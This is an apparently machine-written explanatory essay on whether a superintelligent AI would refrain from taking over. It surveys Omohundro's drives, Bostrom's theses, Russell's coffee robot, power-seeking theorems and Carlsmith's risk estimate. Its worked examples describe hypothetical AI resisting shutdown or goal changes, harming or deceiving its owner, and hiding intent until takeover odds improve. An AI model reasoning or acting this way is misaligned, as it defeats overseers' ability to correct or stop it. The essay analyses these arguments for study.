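# Would a superintelligent AI hesitate to overthrow humanity?

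## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Researchers disagree about whether an AI much more capable than any person would try to take control of the world from humanity. Some people expect that it would hesitate. Their reasons vary, but many start from the observation that winning at chess and governing a city are different kinds of problem, which hardly anyone disputes.

Rittel and Webber's *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) gave an early and detailed account of the difference. They wanted to explain why professions that had paved the streets and cleaned the water were now failing at poverty and crime. A chess player looking for checkmate in five moves knows what the task is and when it is done. The rules cover every situation, and the player can try again after a loss, which rarely matters to anyone outside the game. A planner trying to reduce street crime has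 no list of permitted moves, and Rittel and Webber's own examples range from disarming the police to shooting all the criminals. The work has no natural end, so the planner stops when time, money or patience runs out. Different groups judge the result by different standards, and a mistake such as a badly sited freeway can't easily be undone.

Even the evidence is hard to interpret. If a city hires more police and recorded offences still go up, the hiring may have failed, or offences might have risen faster without it. The city cannot rerun the year without the extra police to find out.

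A closed domain is a task whose rules, possible moves and test of success are fixed in advance, such as chess or checking a mathematical proof. Politics is an open-ended domain, where what matters, what can happen and what counts as success are not fixed in advance, and people argue about all three as they go. The line between the two is blurry in places. For example, a program may pass a fixed set of tests and still be one that nobody needed. Rittel and Webber were also writing about human planners, so their argument shows that cities are hard to govern, but not whether a machine would govern them worse than people do.

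Machines won many of their most famous victories in closed domains. Quanta Magazine (2018) describes how AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go from the rules alone. It began with random moves, played against itself, and learned after each game what had led to a win. It then won 100 games to none against the earlier DeepMind program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

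The method behind this is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour during training to earn a higher score. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, list four parts such a system usually has. A policy determines what it does in a given situation. A reward signal supplies the score. A value function estimates how good a situation is in the long run, so a program can learn to give up a piece now for a win later. A model of the environment predicts the result of each move. In Go the reward signal is easy to write, since the rules determine who won. For a city somebody would have to invent it, and Rittel and Webber thought that constructing the measure of performance was probably more essential than searching for the plan that scores best on it.

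### Superintelligence and takeover

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, including strategy and social skill. Nobody has built one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building such systems, uses a definition at least as strict. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) describes an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones.

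By this definition, a system that proves theorems brilliantly but is hopeless with people is not a superintelligence. So anyone who thinks that a superintelligence could not dominate humanity has two possible arguments. One is that no machine will ever become superintelligent in this sense, because skill in closed domains does not carry over to open-ended ones. The other is that even a superb strategist could not get billions of people to do what it wants. Real systems have so far developed unevenly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, called their abilities "jagged" because leading systems could answer expert-level mathematics questions but still struggled to count the objects in a picture.

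A takeover happens when AI systems gain irreversible control over humanity's future, whether or not anyone dies. Policy documents more often use the term "loss of control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes the safety report's definition, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The paper notes that even the impossible cases need not end in extinction, since people might survive in a marginal position, without control over the world's direction.

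Loss of control is a wider idea than takeover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that people can lose this ability without any AI gaining it. On this account, an AI that badly disrupted the food supply would be a disaster, but it would not have taken over.

A takeover could be gradual as well as sudden. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes a rapid route, through strategic scheming or powerful new technology, and a gradual one, in which AI systems accumulate resources until they control the future. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly distinguishes people passively ceding control from AI systems actively undermining the measures meant to contain them. Hesitation matters most in the active case,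 though a system could also decline power that people offered it.

Researchers disagree about how likely any of this is. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, but still recommends that regulators keep watching for them.

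### Three claims in one sentence

"It would hesitate" can stand for three different claims.

The inability claim is that the system could not take over because it would lack some necessary ability. Mind Matters' *Why AI Chess Champs Are Not Taking Over the World* (2021) gives the popular version, that being unbeatable in a closed world such as chess does not qualify a program to run the open one. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argued more soberly in 2023 that victories at chess, Go and the video game StarCraft do not prove that AI will succeed in the physical world.

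The uncertainty claim is that the system would hold back because it was unsure what is valuable. Rittel and Webber observed that no theory tells a diverse society which state of affairs is best, or even how to find out. A system that knew this and wanted to do right by people might well stop and ask before doing anything it could not undo. But the claim assumes that the system wants to do right by people, because doubt about human values slows down only a system whose own goals depend on what those values are.

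The no-motive claim is that the system would not want power. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, argues that people fear an AI uprising because they habitually ascribe human emotions and drives to machines that have none. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) similarly argues that stories about AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* says such a model has "no self-generated desires or motivations".

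Restraint means not taking power when one could, whatever the reason, so the inability claim, on which the system cannot take over, does not describe restraint.

Human examples show that ability, willingness and understanding do not always go together. George Washington commanded a victorious army in 1783 and might have ruled with it, but he resigned his commission, so he was arguably able and certainly unwilling. *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, in The New Atlantis, uses Vladimir Putin as an example of the opposite case. He had a grand plan and wanted to carry it out, but he ran into what the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called friction: faulty information, broken machines and, above all, other people who did not do what he needed.

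Contraception shows that someone can understand a purpose and be indifferent to it. People know that natural selection gave them a sex drive because it led to offspring, and they use contraception anyway. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be smart enough to avoid misunderstanding our instructions?* applies this analogy to a machine ordered to eradicate cancer, which might kill every living thing that could develop the disease while knowing that nobody meant that. Such a machine understands its instructions but is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what its makers or users intend. It also bears them no ill will. Whether a merely indifferent AI would leave people alone is a separate question, and the online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that it would not.

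Public discussion tends to mix questions of motive and ability. A columnist for the Cyprus Mail (2026) asked ChatGPT whether it could destroy humanity. ChatGPT replied that it had no desires, survival instinct or private agenda, and no command of armies, money or infrastructure unless someone grants it. It concluded that the present system "cannot simply decide to destroy humanity". Giving a chatbot access to a bank account would change its abilities but not its motives. A chatbot's description of its own motives is also weak evidence, since companies train these systems in how to talk about themselves.

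### Goals, and what intelligence has to do with them

Judging the no-motive claim requires distinguishing final goals from instrumental ones. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) illustrates the difference with tax returns. Most adults file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with things they care about, not because they have a drive to fill in forms. The observation that machines lack human passions is about final goals. A machine with no love of power might still find it useful for reaching other goals, and Cashmore himself allows that an unfeeling system competing for resources could develop tendencies toward self-preservation.

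The word "agent" also has two meanings. In current AI work, an agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. Philosophers such as Bostrom use the word for anything, including a person, that chooses actions to reach a goal.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. ("Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph.) His examples are an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay and one whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and that skill can serve any end.

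The thesis has some small exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom has several replies to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would work out what is morally right and then do it. One draws on David Hume's view that a belief never moves anyone to act without an accompanying desire. But the thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Even if a moral belief did motivate an agent, some other desire might be strong enough to override it. Or the agent might be superb at planning but lack whatever else it takes to grasp moral facts. Here Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares normally about his future pains, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational, but the man could still be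 an excellent planner.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It does not say that bad goals are likely, and it is compatible with a superintelligence that wants nothing except to leave people in charge. Bostrom also says explicitly that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. But if the thesis is true, we cannot conclude that an AI would be good just because it would be very intelligent. Philosophers still argue about the thesis. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, while Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018) looks for weaknesses from four directions, one of which is the view that there are objective moral truths.

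An agent with a goal also has to deal with risk. The standard tool for this is expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In an invented example, a system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at −20 because its makers would shut it down, and carrying on under human control at 30. With a 40 percent chance of success, an attempt is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 20 = 28, which is less than 30, so the system does not try. With a 50 percent chance, an attempt is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 40, so it tries. The system wants the same things in both cases, but its good behaviour at 40 percent looks the same to an observer as that of a system with no interest in power.

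### Which case tests which claim

Nine cases bear on the three claims, some on more than one. Two test the inability claim directly: Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's argument that a formal machine could not rule an open world, and the record of recent AI systems in mathematics, persuasion and research, which shows whether their skill stays inside formal domains. The main challenge to the no-motive claim is Stephen Omohundro's chess machine, a thought experiment about why a system with a harmless goal might want power as a means. Experiments in which harming people would serve a model's goal test the same claim on real systems. Joe Carlsmith's six-premise argument covers both motive and ability, because it goes from wanting power to taking it. The central case on the uncertainty claim is the off-switch game, a formal model of a machine that is unsure what people want. The dispute over the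 Maverick Nanny, another thought experiment, is about whether a machine that understands human values would be restrained by that understanding. An economic model in which a superintelligence gains by sparing people fits none of the three claims neatly, because its restraint comes from self-interest. The last case is a real incident, the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, in which some agents held back. Their reasons for doing so matter to all three claims.

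## Omohundro's chess machine and why a machine might want power

Omohundro (2008) makes the best-known argument against the no-motive claim, which is that a machine without human passions has no reason to want power. He imagines a robot that only plays chess and argues that, without special precautions, it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources regardless of who got hurt. His paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, which he first posted online in 2007, calls these tendencies "drives". He expects them in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

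The argument doesn't require the robot to have feelings. In a talk from March 2008, posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. His definition applies whether engineers build the system from neural networks or theorem provers. When he says the robot wants something, he means only that its calculations favour getting it.

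### The drives one by one

The talk begins with self-improvement. Improving its search algorithm takes the robot some effort once and helps it in every later game. But a botched change could accidentally alter its goals and spoil every later game, so the robot has reason to study its own workings first and specify exactly what it is trying to achieve. Omohundro doubts that barriers would prevent self-improvement. If the programmers lock the robot out of its own code, it can treat the lock as another problem to solve, and it might build a second machine to run the improved version.

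Self-improvement should also make the robot more consistent. Omohundro imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, wasting fuel. According to the expected utility theorem in economics, an agent that nobody can exploit through such inconsistencies must act as if it maximized the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. Competition and natural selection remove only the inconsistencies that rivals are currently exploiting, but a machine inspecting its own design could look for all of them.

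Bostrom is less sure about this step. An agent that never meets a crafty bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and removing them takes effort. So the perfectly consistent maximizer is an idealization. Real systems may not come close to it, and most of the other drives depend on how close they come.

Omohundro also argues that the robot would protect its goals. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later restatement, he supposes that someone tries to make the robot play checkers as well. The robot resists because it judges the change by its present goal, and a future with checkers has less chess. He allows some exceptions. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might prefer altered goals to destruction. He credits the researcher Carl Shulman with another case, in which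 an agent gives itself a real desire for revenge so that others will believe its threats.

A chess robot with a badly written goal could stop playing chess. It presumably has a counter that records its wins, and if its goal is to make that counter as high as possible, it can raise the number directly. Rats behaved similarly when scientists wired their pleasure centres to a button, ignoring food and sex to keep pressing it. Omohundro thinks designers can avoid this problem in the robot by writing its goal in terms of games won in the world.

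Self-protection is the drive that matters most for takeover. A chess robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has reason to stop people from unplugging it. This undermines roboticists' common reassurance that they can always unplug the machine. If the robot expects its owner to keep trying to unplug it, killing the owner would serve its goal, and nothing in that goal counts against murder. The robot would also have reason to store backups in several places and make copies of itself. Each copy would still protect itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to chess than of the others'.

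The robot needs computing power, and it could use money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro concludes that it would have reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would want resources early, so that it could use them for longer and keep others from taking them. It would also try to waste nothing, moving computing power to the parts of itself where more would help most.

Omohundro compares the result to a paranoid sociopath fixated on chess, but he never says that every advanced machine must behave this way. He recommends building cooperative goals into these systems and creating and enforcing laws for them, much as societies already do for dangerous people. His critics later proposed something quite similar.

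### Bostrom's general version

Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower can sometimes resist. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some things would make an agent more likely to reach its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology, and resources.

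Each of these drives has limits. Survival is useful to an agent only if its goal extends into the future. Software that can copy itself may have no reason to protect a particular copy, provided that something with the same goal survives. Intelligence takes time and energy, and a sea squirt larva digests part of its brain once it has attached itself permanently to a suitable rock. An agent with good advisers may also need less intelligence of its own.

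Even an agent with a modest goal may keep seeking more resources. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can count them again to be sure, build better instruments, and count them once more. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent keeps going as long as checking has no downside for it and it has nothing better to do.

Much depends on that condition, which Bostrom thinks could hold for a superintelligence that has no rivals and whose mature technology makes new resources extremely easy to acquire. He concedes that an agent without such technology may find expansion a waste of effort, and that the possible existence of other superintelligences adds strategic complications nobody fully understands. An agent may also cooperate with people because doing so serves its goals, but Bostrom warns that a machine calculating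 the digits of pi would stop cooperating once it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity.

### The objection from evolution

Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador rejected this whole way of thinking in a 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in the history of our species. Among often violent primates, intelligence helped individuals gain status and have offspring. They added that survival instincts came from natural selection, which AI systems never went through.

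LeCun and Zador draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Others also suspect that the fear of power-seeking AI comes from projecting human traits onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2020 exchange involving the psychologist Steven Pinker as another source for this view.

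The animals do show that intelligence doesn't automatically bring a desire to dominate, and Omohundro and Bostrom agree. LeCun and Zador write that intelligence supplies the means to a goal, not the goal itself, which is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The chess robot has no testosterone or survival instinct, and it resists its owner because it can't win games if it is unplugged. So the objection refutes the idea that a machine would seek power for its own sake, but not Omohundro's argument.

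Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* has a more useful version of the evolutionary argument. It responds to Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who thinks that competition between companies and between militaries amounts to natural selection and will favour selfish systems. Human Progress compares AI development to dog breeding. Breeders remove aggressive animals, and AI companies similarly rework chatbots that frighten their customers. In a Douglas Adams novel, a cow recommends the best cuts of its own body to diners, and Human Progress argues that a machine should ideally be just as willing to let people switch it off.

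This addresses Omohundro's argument, because selection for obedience could counteract a drive. However, breeders can select only on behaviour they observe, and a willing system may behave the same way as one that is waiting for better odds. Human Progress also concedes that cattle still have an instinct for self-preservation after thousands of years of breeding. AI systems have no wild ancestors to inherit this instinct from, but on Omohundro's account they could have it without inheriting it.

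### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the same argument with a simpler machine. In his 2016 Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he describes a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if somebody turns it off, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch. LeCun and Russell argued about this example on Facebook in 2019, and a reader preserved the thread as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

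In the thread, Russell describes the scenario as a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. It specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and the rewards. The robot's only reward comes from the coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch the robot off, but the robot can press a button that disables the person. Pressing the button carries no penalty, so the best plan includes pressing it. Russell calls this "a simple mathematical observation" that involves no hatred and no survival instinct.

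Whether the robot disables its off switch depends on how much time and effort that takes. Suppose that the coffee is worth 10 to the robot, the chance that someone switches the robot off on the way is 20 percent, and disabling the switch takes time and effort worth 1. Going straight for the coffee has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Disabling the switch first has a value of 10 − 1 = 9, so the robot disables it. It would do the same whenever the time and effort were worth less than 0.2 × 10 = 2, the expected loss from being switched off. Russell's button takes no time or effort, so any risk of being switched off is enough for the robot to press it.

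LeCun claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones, and this example gives his claim some support. Staying switched on is worth only 2 to this robot, while a designer could make a built-in fear of death as strong as they liked. But the value of staying on grows with the value of the task. If the task is worth 1,000 and the risk is the same, staying on is worth 200.

LeCun also argued that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. Bostrom's paperclip counter suggests that it might still have a reason to stay on and check. But if the robot is 99.9 percent sure that the cup arrived, staying on to fix a possible mistake is worth at most 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, far less than it would lose by disabling the switch. LeCun is therefore right about the coffee robot unless it would lose almost nothing by tampering. Omohundro's chess robot, however, is never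 finished, because its goal is to win as many games as possible.

Zador questioned whether attacking people would be the best plan, since they might retaliate. Suppose attacking the owner lowers the robot's score by 1 and brings a 30 percent chance that other people stop the robot before the coffee arrives. The attack is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, which is less than 8, so the robot leaves the owner alone. Zador added that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid. Even if Zador is right that the robot would be less likely to kill, people still wouldn't control it.

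LeCun mainly replied that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a machine without safeguards, any more than they would build a car without brakes. The designers can add a penalty for disabling the switch to the robot's objective. With a penalty of 5, disabling the switch is worth 10 − 1 − 5 = 4, so the robot goes straight for the coffee. Any penalty above 1 would have been enough.

Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such caveats to list. Russell likewise saw no hope of working out the right objective in advance and putting it into the machine. The same numbers illustrate their worry. Suppose the robot can also keep the owner out by locking the kitchen door behind it. After a deduction of 1.5 for locking the door, this option is worth 8.5, which is more than 8, and the penalty on the switch doesn't apply. The designers add a penalty for locking doors.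 The robot then finds that it can send the owner to the wrong room with a false message, which is worth 8.2 after a deduction of 1.8.

Every patch works, but the robot then switches to the best remaining trick that the designers missed. To stop it, they have to cover everything that would keep it running and reduce its payoff by less than 2. They might manage that for a machine with wheels and one arm, but a superintelligence would by definition have options that its designers hadn't thought of. Penalties can also be too small for the task. If the job is worth 100, going straight is worth 80 and disabling the switch is worth 100 − 1 − 5 = 94, so the old penalty of 5 no longer deters the robot, and the designers would need one above 19.

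LeCun acknowledged that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, and wrote that objectives must therefore be easy to change. He pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks when the bad effects emerged. Russell thought this example proved his own case, because a very powerful system had run for years on the wrong objective.

LeCun and Russell were both right about Facebook. The company chose badly and later corrected the mistake, which it could do because its ranking software had no means of resisting. The coffee robot might have the means. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that its owner, instead of switching it off, will reassign it to the dishes when it is halfway to the café. Either way the robot would fail to fetch the coffee, so it has the same reason to prevent reassignment as to prevent being switched off. LeCun's method works only if the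 machine can't block the correction or has no reason to. Russell proposes making the machine unsure of its objective, an idea that the off-switch game examines.

LeCun's other replies were about whether a machine could seize power. He argued that even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, and that a specialized machine built to stop it would win if both had similar computing power. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the discussion, thought Russell was worried that these guardian machines would be armed and might be misaligned themselves. Bengio thought the disagreement came down to whether people could solve misalignment, and suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9 percent chance of success while Russell would not.

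LeCun also objected that almost no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. People trained systems in advance, and the systems then did their tasks without using the objective again. Today's AI agents have weakened this objection, but part of it still holds, because a model that got high scores in training doesn't necessarily go on to calculate how to get more.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

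Russell's example has one goal in one small world, and he chose both. To find out how common the result is, Turner and colleagues used the same kind of model without fixing the reward, and worked out which actions are best for most of the rewards an agent might have.

A small decision tree shows the idea. The robot can go left, where someone shuts it down, or right, into a workshop from which it can reach either of two rooms and stay there.

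```
start ── left ─── shutdown
   │
   └──── right ── workshop ── room B
                     │
                     └─────── room C
```

Three different rewards, say 9, 5 and 1, can be assigned to shutdown, room B and room C in six ways. Shutdown gets the 9 in two of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other four. So going right is best in four cases out of six for a robot that cares only about where it ends up. The particular numbers make no difference. Whenever shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with room B's produces a case in which going right is best. If there were 999 rooms instead of two, shutdown would be best in only one case in a thousand.

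Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it, roughly, by how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible rewards. Suppose each of the three end points gets a random reward between 0 and 1. The reward for shutdown averages 1/2. In the workshop the robot can choose the better of two rooms, and the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3. The workshop therefore gives the robot more power than shutdown does.

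The theorems extend this to much larger and less predictable environments. Suppose the long-run possibilities after one action include a relabelled copy of those after another. Then, under certain conditions, however rewards are assigned, shuffling them among the outcomes produces at least as many versions that favour the first action as favour the second. A shut-down agent has only one possibility left, so agents that maximize their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, most ways of assigning rewards make it best to dodge the nearby ghost, even though most have nothing to do with the game's real score.

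Nothing in the proof refers to human psychology, so it counters the objection that power seems useful to a machine only because we project human motives onto it. But the proof covers optimal behaviour in a finite environment that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues admit that trained systems are rarely optimal in complex settings, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. The agent also has to care about the long run. In their example, an agent that cares only about the next step is just as likely to go left as right.

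Keeping options open can also be harmless. A robot crossing a room, for example, would tend not to break a vase, because it couldn't undo the damage. A takeover requires taking power away from others, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power does that.

"Most" in the theorems refers to a count of reshuffled rewards, but developers don't pick rewards by shuffling. Someone designing the robot in the small tree could deliberately give shutdown the 9. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The coffee robot's penalties were an attempt to write such a reward, and they kept leaving things out.

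### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes two claims in Bostrom's thesis. The first is that power, technology and resources would be useful to a superintelligence. The second is that it would be rational for a superintelligence to pursue them. Being a billionaire would probably help Gallow with his goals, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take too much of his time and he might well fail. In the coffee example, staying on is always worth 2, but the robot should do it only when that means giving up less than 2.

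Turner and colleagues found something similar in their own framework. In one environment they describe, gaining power is a detour for most rewards, so an agent does better by pursuing its goal directly.

Some might respond that a superintelligence could acquire resources at so little cost that the distinction hardly matters. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low already assumes something about the agent's desires. That seems hasty, because the coffee robot's cost of 1 included time, and a faster robot with the same goal would lose less of it. But he is right that we can't infer the costs from intelligence alone, since an agent might object to the means themselves.

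Gallow then looks for tendencies himself. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices those desires would favour. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. Finding some desires that lead to power-seeking therefore doesn't show that Sia would probably seek power, because that depends on how likely those desires are.

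Gallow does find that Sia would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, and give her more choices later. He finds no such bias towards survival, greater intelligence, new technology or resources. The third bias resembles what Turner and colleagues proved, but Gallow denies that it amounts to seeking power in the ordinary sense. For instance, a highly paid job with a ten-year contract brings more money but fewer choices. He concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

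One of Gallow's examples is a machine that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or redesigning itself would delay the milk, so the example is a good reply to the idea that every goal leads to limitless expansion. But the machine still faces the same calculation as the coffee robot if someone might turn it off on its way to the shop.

The assumption of random desires can also mislead. Gallow himself notes that a system trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than some arbitrary thing. Training could make a system safer than one with random desires. On the other hand, random desires include the desire for immediate shutdown, which would stop a coffee robot from fetching coffee. Developers want systems that finish their work, and most work is easier to finish while switched on, so training could also favor systems that want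 to stay on.

David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges arguments of this kind, which appeal to the difficulty of finding useful goals for which power wouldn't be valuable. Like Gallow, Thorstad distinguishes between what would help an agent reach its goal and what the agent is likely to pursue. For example, an extra million dollars would help with almost any errand, but hardly anyone robs a bank to get it. This criticism is harder to apply to avoiding shutdown, which can take little effort and may be necessary to complete the task at all.

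Philosophers have also questioned other parts of Bostrom's thesis. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a third author, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Goal preservation is the one item on Bostrom's list that Gallow's analysis supported, although an agent could tend to keep its goals without being required to. If the argument is right, LeCun's plan to change a machine's objective after deployment faces one fewer obstacle. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines two leading accounts of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and argues that neither supports the dangerous version of Bostrom's thesis.

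In an older criticism, *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) argues that the drives are less threatening in an AI that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. The lower its chance of success, the less motive it has to try, and its choice also depends heavily on what it can expect from cooperating instead.

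## Carlsmith's six premises and the step from wanting power to taking it

Omohundro and his critics argued mostly about whether a machine would have good reason to want power. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also considered whether a machine would succeed in taking power. Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, listed six premises that would all have to be true for misaligned AI to cause an existential catastrophe (a drastic loss in what humanity's future could be worth) by 2070, and gave each a probability. He has since raised his overall estimate, so his original figures are now more useful as an exact statement of the argument than as a forecast.

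Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes plans and carries them out, and it understands reasonably well what gaining power would accomplish. It need not be superintelligent, because it could still be bad at many other things.

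| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe APS systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some APS systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power to them | 40% | 5.4% |
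| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, so Carlsmith can multiply the probabilities together. The first is his own forecast of AI progress. He gives the second premise 80 percent because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for many jobs, though collections of specialised systems might do those jobs instead.

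In the third premise, "safe" means only that a system won't seek power in the situations it meets after release. Its owners can make this more likely by limiting its abilities and monitoring it. Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a system that is safe in every situation, because developers select systems by their behaviour and don't directly control their objectives. But he thinks selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. He is also unsure how often an unsafe system would look good enough to release. It could pretend to be safe, but it would have to care about being released and avoid being caught by people looking for deception.

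The fourth premise requires a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and everyone involved would have strong reasons to prevent it. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to come first, so people would also have to ignore those warnings. He still gives the premise a 65 percent probability, because he expects some developers to be careless and their competitors to feel pressure to keep up.

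The step from wanting power to taking it is mostly in the fifth premise. An AI could cause a trillion dollars of damage without coming close to taking over. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, and humans remained in control. After a disaster caused by AI, people would try to correct the problem, and they might succeed.

Carlsmith worries that the problem would resist correction. A power-seeking system would try to spread, unlike nuclear contamination, which is merely hard to clean up. The system might behave well for years after its release because an open attempt to take power wasn't yet worth the risk. If other misaligned systems then disrupted society badly enough, its odds would improve and its behaviour could change. Carlsmith also considers a compromise in which people share power with a system that has made too many copies of itself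 to destroy. He doubts that this would last, since the system would still have reasons to want more power.

Carlsmith gives the inability claim substantial weight. Even if misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, he thinks a takeover is less likely than not. A reader who is certain of the third and fourth premises but otherwise accepts his figures would put the probability of all six premises being true at 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 20 percent.

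The sixth premise leaves a 5 percent chance that losing power to AI would not be a catastrophe. One reason to hope so is that all very intelligent minds might come to value what is right, but Carlsmith, like Bostrom, rejects this idea. Making a machine smarter won't turn it against the goal it was built for, even if that goal is to lose at chess.

Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on the overall probability. It ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent when he used low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. People may also hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so an argument with more premises tends to produce a lower number. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5 percent, though by then he was used to thinking in terms of six. In May 2022 he raised his estimate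 to more than 10 percent. Modest changes to the premises are enough to produce such an increase. For example, raising the third and fifth from 40 to 60 percent each would bring the overall probability to 11.6 percent.

### Takeover as the default

MIRI's research leadership gives a far higher estimate in *The Problem*, putting the probability of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Six premises would have to average more than 98 percent for their product to reach 90 percent, and Carlsmith gives none of his a probability that high.

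MIRI would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. It is more confident about the consequences, and treats Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises as nearly certain once somebody builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

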